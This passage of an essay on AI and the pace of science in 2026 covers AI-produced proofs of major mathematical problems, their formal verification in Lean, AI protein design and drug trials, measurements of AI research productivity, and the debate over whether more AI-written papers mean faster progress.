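| Yang–Mills existence | Pure Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions | 37 days from written proof to computer-checkable version |
| Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture | For yes-or-no questions on most random inputs, a quantum computer cannot get by with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary one | Third day of a run |
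| Riemann hypothesis | All the "non-trivial" zeros of the zeta function, which is closely tied to the prime numbers, lie on one line | About six weeks |
| Invariant subspace problem | Some bounded linear operators on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space map no closed subspace into itself, apart from trivial ones | Not reported |

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the effort behind a proof. About 10,000 AI agents worked at the same time, sending 2.7 million messages and producing about 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly a million books' worth of text. Putting the proof into a form that a computer could check took another 17 hours. Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy* reports that OpenAI's researchers estimated that running so many agents cost millions of dollars.

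That seems cheap for a problem that had been open for about ninety years. Three million dollars would pay twenty mathematicians $150,000 each for one year. But the cost of the run excludes training the model, and more than half of the 300 billion tokens used in the whole effort went to other problems.

It also matters how much sooner the answer came than it would have without AI. For Navier–Stokes, the gain may be small. Mathematicians were already closing in, and Martin Hairer, a winner of the Fields Medal, told NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that everyone expected this Millennium Prize problem to fall next. For the Riemann hypothesis, the gain looks much larger. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, and forecasters still expected a proof around 2035 a week before the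 announcement, according to a comment quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. (Another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, had drafted a proof of about 940 pages without AI, but by his own account it was far from ready.)

The Riemann proof also depended more on a person than the others did. Anthropic reported that Claude had tried to settle the hypothesis in August and failed, though it produced a new partial result. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* explains that in the successful attempt, Levent Alpöge steered the search towards certain approaches while Claude developed the arguments and far outpaced him near the end. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* notes that other recent AI results do not seem to have needed a human expert in this way.

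Two of the other proofs were much quicker or shorter. The Quantum Insider reports that the start-up Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture in early November with a research system running an unreleased Anthropic model. The mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras describes a five-page counterexample, posted by Anthropic on 2 December, that settles the invariant subspace problem. An internal Anthropic model found the argument.

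The Yang–Mills proof may be the best evidence of what extra research effort can do. Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces, and the proof builds on a very complicated programme that Tadeusz Balaban started in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the prize problem, says in Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* that ten Balabans would have finished the work by the 1990s. If he is right, the field had the main ideas but too few people able to carry them through, a shortage that AI researchers can relieve. The problem also asks for a proof of the "mass gap", which means that the theory predicts no massless particles. Witten guesses that this proof is still far off because nobody has laid a similar foundation for it.

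Some of the rush in 2026 therefore probably comes from clearing a backlog. Mathematicians had left unsolved many problems that needed a long and difficult combination of known methods, and a new tool can solve those quickly. When researchers analysed OpenAI's October proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a step towards the full Riemann hypothesis, they found many familiar ideas. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating thought people might have lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put them together. But the proof of the full hypothesis looked completely different to him at first glance. If most of the remaining problems need ideas that nobody has had, the pace may drop once the backlog is gone.

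### Why mathematics suits AI

Mathematicians can test a proof without a laboratory, and a computer can do most of the checking if the proof is written in a language such as Lean. Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean on 20 November. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that dozens of people had compiled the code and that several independent checking programs had accepted the proof.

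Quick checks also help while an AI is looking for a proof. It can try thousands of arguments and discard the ones that fail, using only computing power. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes on the proof, expects the same methods to make AI very good at anything people can test definitively, including research on AI itself. But *Understanding AI* suggests that the skill may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding.

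A computer can confirm that a proof is valid, but people have to check that it proves the right thing. This was easy for the Riemann hypothesis, because Lean's shared library already contained an expert-vetted statement of it. There was no such agreed test for Yang–Mills. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, explain that OpenAI's formal theorem was at first a bit too weak to show that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed, and said they were satisfied on 10 November, about two weeks after OpenAI's announcement.

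The mathematical physicist Peter Woit still objects, arguing in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official problem excludes this weak kind of existence unless one also proves further properties of the theory. His objection concerns whether the theorem counts as part of the prize problem and does not affect the validity of the proof. OpenAI finished the written proof on 9 September and the Lean version on 16 October, according to the announcement quoted in *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, an earlier post on the same blog.

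A valid Lean proof also doesn't guarantee that the accompanying paper is right. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes does not match its written proof, according to *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* in the Hindustan Times. Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

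### Answers without explanations

Mathematicians value a proof partly for the methods it gives them. Tao said in March 2026 that they prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis because a solution should require a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas.

So far, people have learned little from these proofs. The Navier–Stokes manuscript is 166 pages long, and the Oxford mathematician James Maynard told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. Alpöge published a short note on his approach to the Riemann hypothesis, but experts told Quanta Magazine that the note did not make sense to them. Alpöge does not yet understand every argument in the proof. According to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, he has also admitted that the code is "full of garbage" and expects others to simplify it a great deal.

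OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the company's manuscripts "raw research data", which is a fair description. AI has greatly increased the number of theorems that mathematicians know to be true, but someone still has to turn the proofs into explanations. That work may go quickly, since AI can help with it too. For now, the number of proved results is growing much faster than anyone's understanding of them.

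### Experiments still take years

In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its general-purpose GPT-6 models could design proteins to bind to chosen targets. Specialised models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. About 11% of the designs bound in tests on five targets, according to UA.News' summary of a *Nature* news report.

Even a success rate of one in nine is useful, because laboratories can test many designs at once. If each design has an independent 11% chance of binding, a laboratory that tests twenty has a 90% chance of finding at least one that binds. AI therefore replaces a slow step, design, and leaves a fairly quick one, testing. But besides binding, a drug must reach the right tissue, do no serious harm and make patients better.

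Rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring, has gone much further. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI to find both the target and the molecule, and says this took about 18 months. Trials in people began around the start of 2022. On 9 September 2026 the company gave the drug to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large final test before approval. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well. By then, testing in people would have taken about eight years. Even if AI had found the target and the molecule instantly, patients would get the drug only about 18 months sooner.

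AI could still help with the trials by choosing drugs that are more likely to work. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. Doubling the success rate would roughly halve the number of trials needed for each approved drug, even if every trial took as long as before. One drug in Phase 3 isn't enough to tell whether AI is raising the success rate.

A project on brain disease has the same bottleneck. On his blog Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith quotes OpenAI's account of the project, in which thousands of AI agents examined data on how disabling particular genes affects mouse brain cells. Each agent took one gene, searched the literature and proposed an explanation. OpenAI's team estimated that people would have needed months to a year to work through the genes one at a time. The agents reproduced earlier findings and added new leads, but the leads only help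 scientists decide which experiments to do next.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

AI companies say that AI speeds up their own research, but as Tadepalli points out, each company reports a different statistic, and there is no standard measure. The share of code that AI writes, for instance, can rise a lot while research speeds up only a little. If coding takes 40% of a researcher's time, an AI that did all of it instantly would raise that researcher's output by at most two thirds.

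People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a trial published in 2025, METR gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks from their own open-source projects and decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. With AI they took 19% longer, but afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster. The tools dated from early 2025, so the slowdown is weak evidence about the much stronger agents of late 2026. The trial is still a good reason to distrust companies' surveys of their own staff.

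METR's time horizons are a better sign of progress. They have doubled every four to seven months, but the resources used to develop AI have also grown very fast.

By Tadepalli's figures, the horizons grew about sevenfold a year, but much of that growth came from more computing. He estimates that better software alone would have lengthened them only about 2.4-fold a year, roughly the rate at which research staff grew at leading laboratories.

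Research productivity in AI therefore fell by more than half each year when measured as Bloom and colleagues did, by percentage growth per researcher. In absolute terms, each researcher contributed about as much as before. The figures cover somewhat different periods, and the strongest AI assistance arrived only in 2026, so a recent jump in productivity would barely show. But there is no sign in them that AI had made AI researchers several times as productive in the preceding years, though such a gain could have been hidden if ideas were getting harder to find almost as quickly.

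### More papers on fewer topics

Most scientists use AI less intensively than the laboratories that build it. According to OpenAI's *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (2026), about 1.3 million people a week used ChatGPT for advanced science and mathematics, sending 8.4 million messages, or six to seven each. Mathematicians have adopted AI especially quickly, and about half of new mathematics papers now disclose some use of it.

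The largest study of what scientists produce with AI appeared in *Nature* in January 2026 and covers 41 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. But the range of topics under study shrank by 4.63%, and researchers engaged 22% less with one another's work. In the magazine *Persuasion*, the neuroscientist Tim Requarth attributes the narrowing to AI's need for large datasets, which he says leads scientists who use it to move towards questions with plenty of data and neglect others that may matter more.

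The threefold difference is almost certainly larger than the effect of AI itself. Scientists were not randomly assigned to use AI, and those with big teams, good funding and technical skills were probably more likely to adopt it and would have published more anyway. The narrowing is small but harder to dismiss. If AI tripled output, covering 5% less ground would be a small loss, unless the most important discoveries lay in the neglected part, as Lem feared.

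A separate study in *Science* looked at more than two million preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. Scientists who used language models posted 36 to 60% more preprints. Complex writing used to be associated with a higher chance of publication, but in papers written with AI it was associated with a lower one. Requarth suggests that polished prose may now hide weak work. If so, editors and reviewers have lost a quick way to judge papers just as they have many more to read. Even good papers would add to the slowdown if Chu and Evans are right that large fields progress more slowly because scientists can't read everything.

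### Could AI slow science down?

The number of papers published each year rose 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, but Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue on their blog AI Snake Oil that scientific progress stayed constant or slowed. They call this the production-progress paradox. They argue that using AI to write more papers is like adding lanes to a highway when a toll booth is causing the traffic jam.

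They also worry that AI will help scientists do more work within wrong theories. Before geologists accepted that continents move, they tried to explain mountains by the cooling of the Earth. More papers on cooling would not have produced the theory of plate tectonics.

Narayanan and Kapoor overstate their case when they claim that progress has been flat or slowing by any available measure. The disruption score, one of their main examples, depends heavily on how complete the citation records are. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, earned its makers a Nobel Prize, yet the paper on it does not score as disruptive, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge.

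Smith reads much of the same evidence and predicts a golden age of science over the next few decades. He gives three main reasons:

- **More researchers.** People can run more AI researchers by building more chips. An AI also reaches the frontier of a field quickly, so it escapes the burden of knowledge.
- **Faster theory.** AI is so good at mathematics that it could explain new experimental results at least ten times as fast as people do.
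- **Wider reading.** AI can combine methods from fields that no single person could master, as it already does in mathematics.

The second reason is weaker than the other two. Smith himself says that the theoretical part of research is usually short, and that Watson and Crick needed only about a year to work out the structure of DNA once they had the data. He also cites a proof that the Standard Model of particle physics can be mathematically well defined, but by 25 November Douglas and colleagues had assessed only the part on pure Yang–Mills theory.

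The two sides disagree mainly about why science became less productive. If ideas have become harder to find, more researchers will help even if each adds less than the last, and Smith is right to expect a large gain. If scientists are short of attention, or universities reward the wrong work, more output could make things worse. Narayanan and Kapoor find the first explanation unconvincing, because people have often declared a field exhausted shortly before a revolution. But discoveries could have been getting harder to make even though those revolutions show they hadn't run out.

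Mathematics now offers some support for both. The hundreds of solved problems are hard to reconcile with a general slowdown, and computers can check proofs without a referee. But the bottleneck has moved to the next stage, where a few experts must work out what the proofs mean. Other sciences have no equivalent of Lean to sort good papers from bad ones, so Narayanan and Kapoor's warning applies more strongly to them.

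Smith concedes that AI has been improving more slowly at open-ended conceptual research and may need people's help with it for a long time, though he thinks it probably won't.

### A test with a cutoff of 1911

Most of AI's famous results answer questions that people had already posed. Hassabis's Einstein Test would show whether AI can also find a new theory, by training a model only on knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it comes up with general relativity.

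Einstein completed general relativity in 1915, but much of the material was available by 1911. Physicists had special relativity, and Einstein had realised that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable. Mathematicians had the geometry of curved spaces, much of it due to Riemann. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory allows. Nobody had yet connected these and concluded that gravity is the curvature of space and time.

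Passing the test would be very strong evidence that AI can do more than recombine its training data, or else evidence that recombination is enough to make a scientific revolution. Failing it would be harder to interpret, because far less text survives from before 1911 than today's models are trained on, and a system might fail for lack of data. The people running the test would also know the answer and could easily give it away by asking about Mercury or curved space.

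The test is also easier than real research in one respect, because the judges would recognise the right theory, whereas a physicist in 1911 would have had to pick it out from its rivals. Mercury's orbit could have served as a check straight away, but astronomers had to wait for the eclipse of 1919 to find out whether the Sun bends starlight as much as Einstein predicted.
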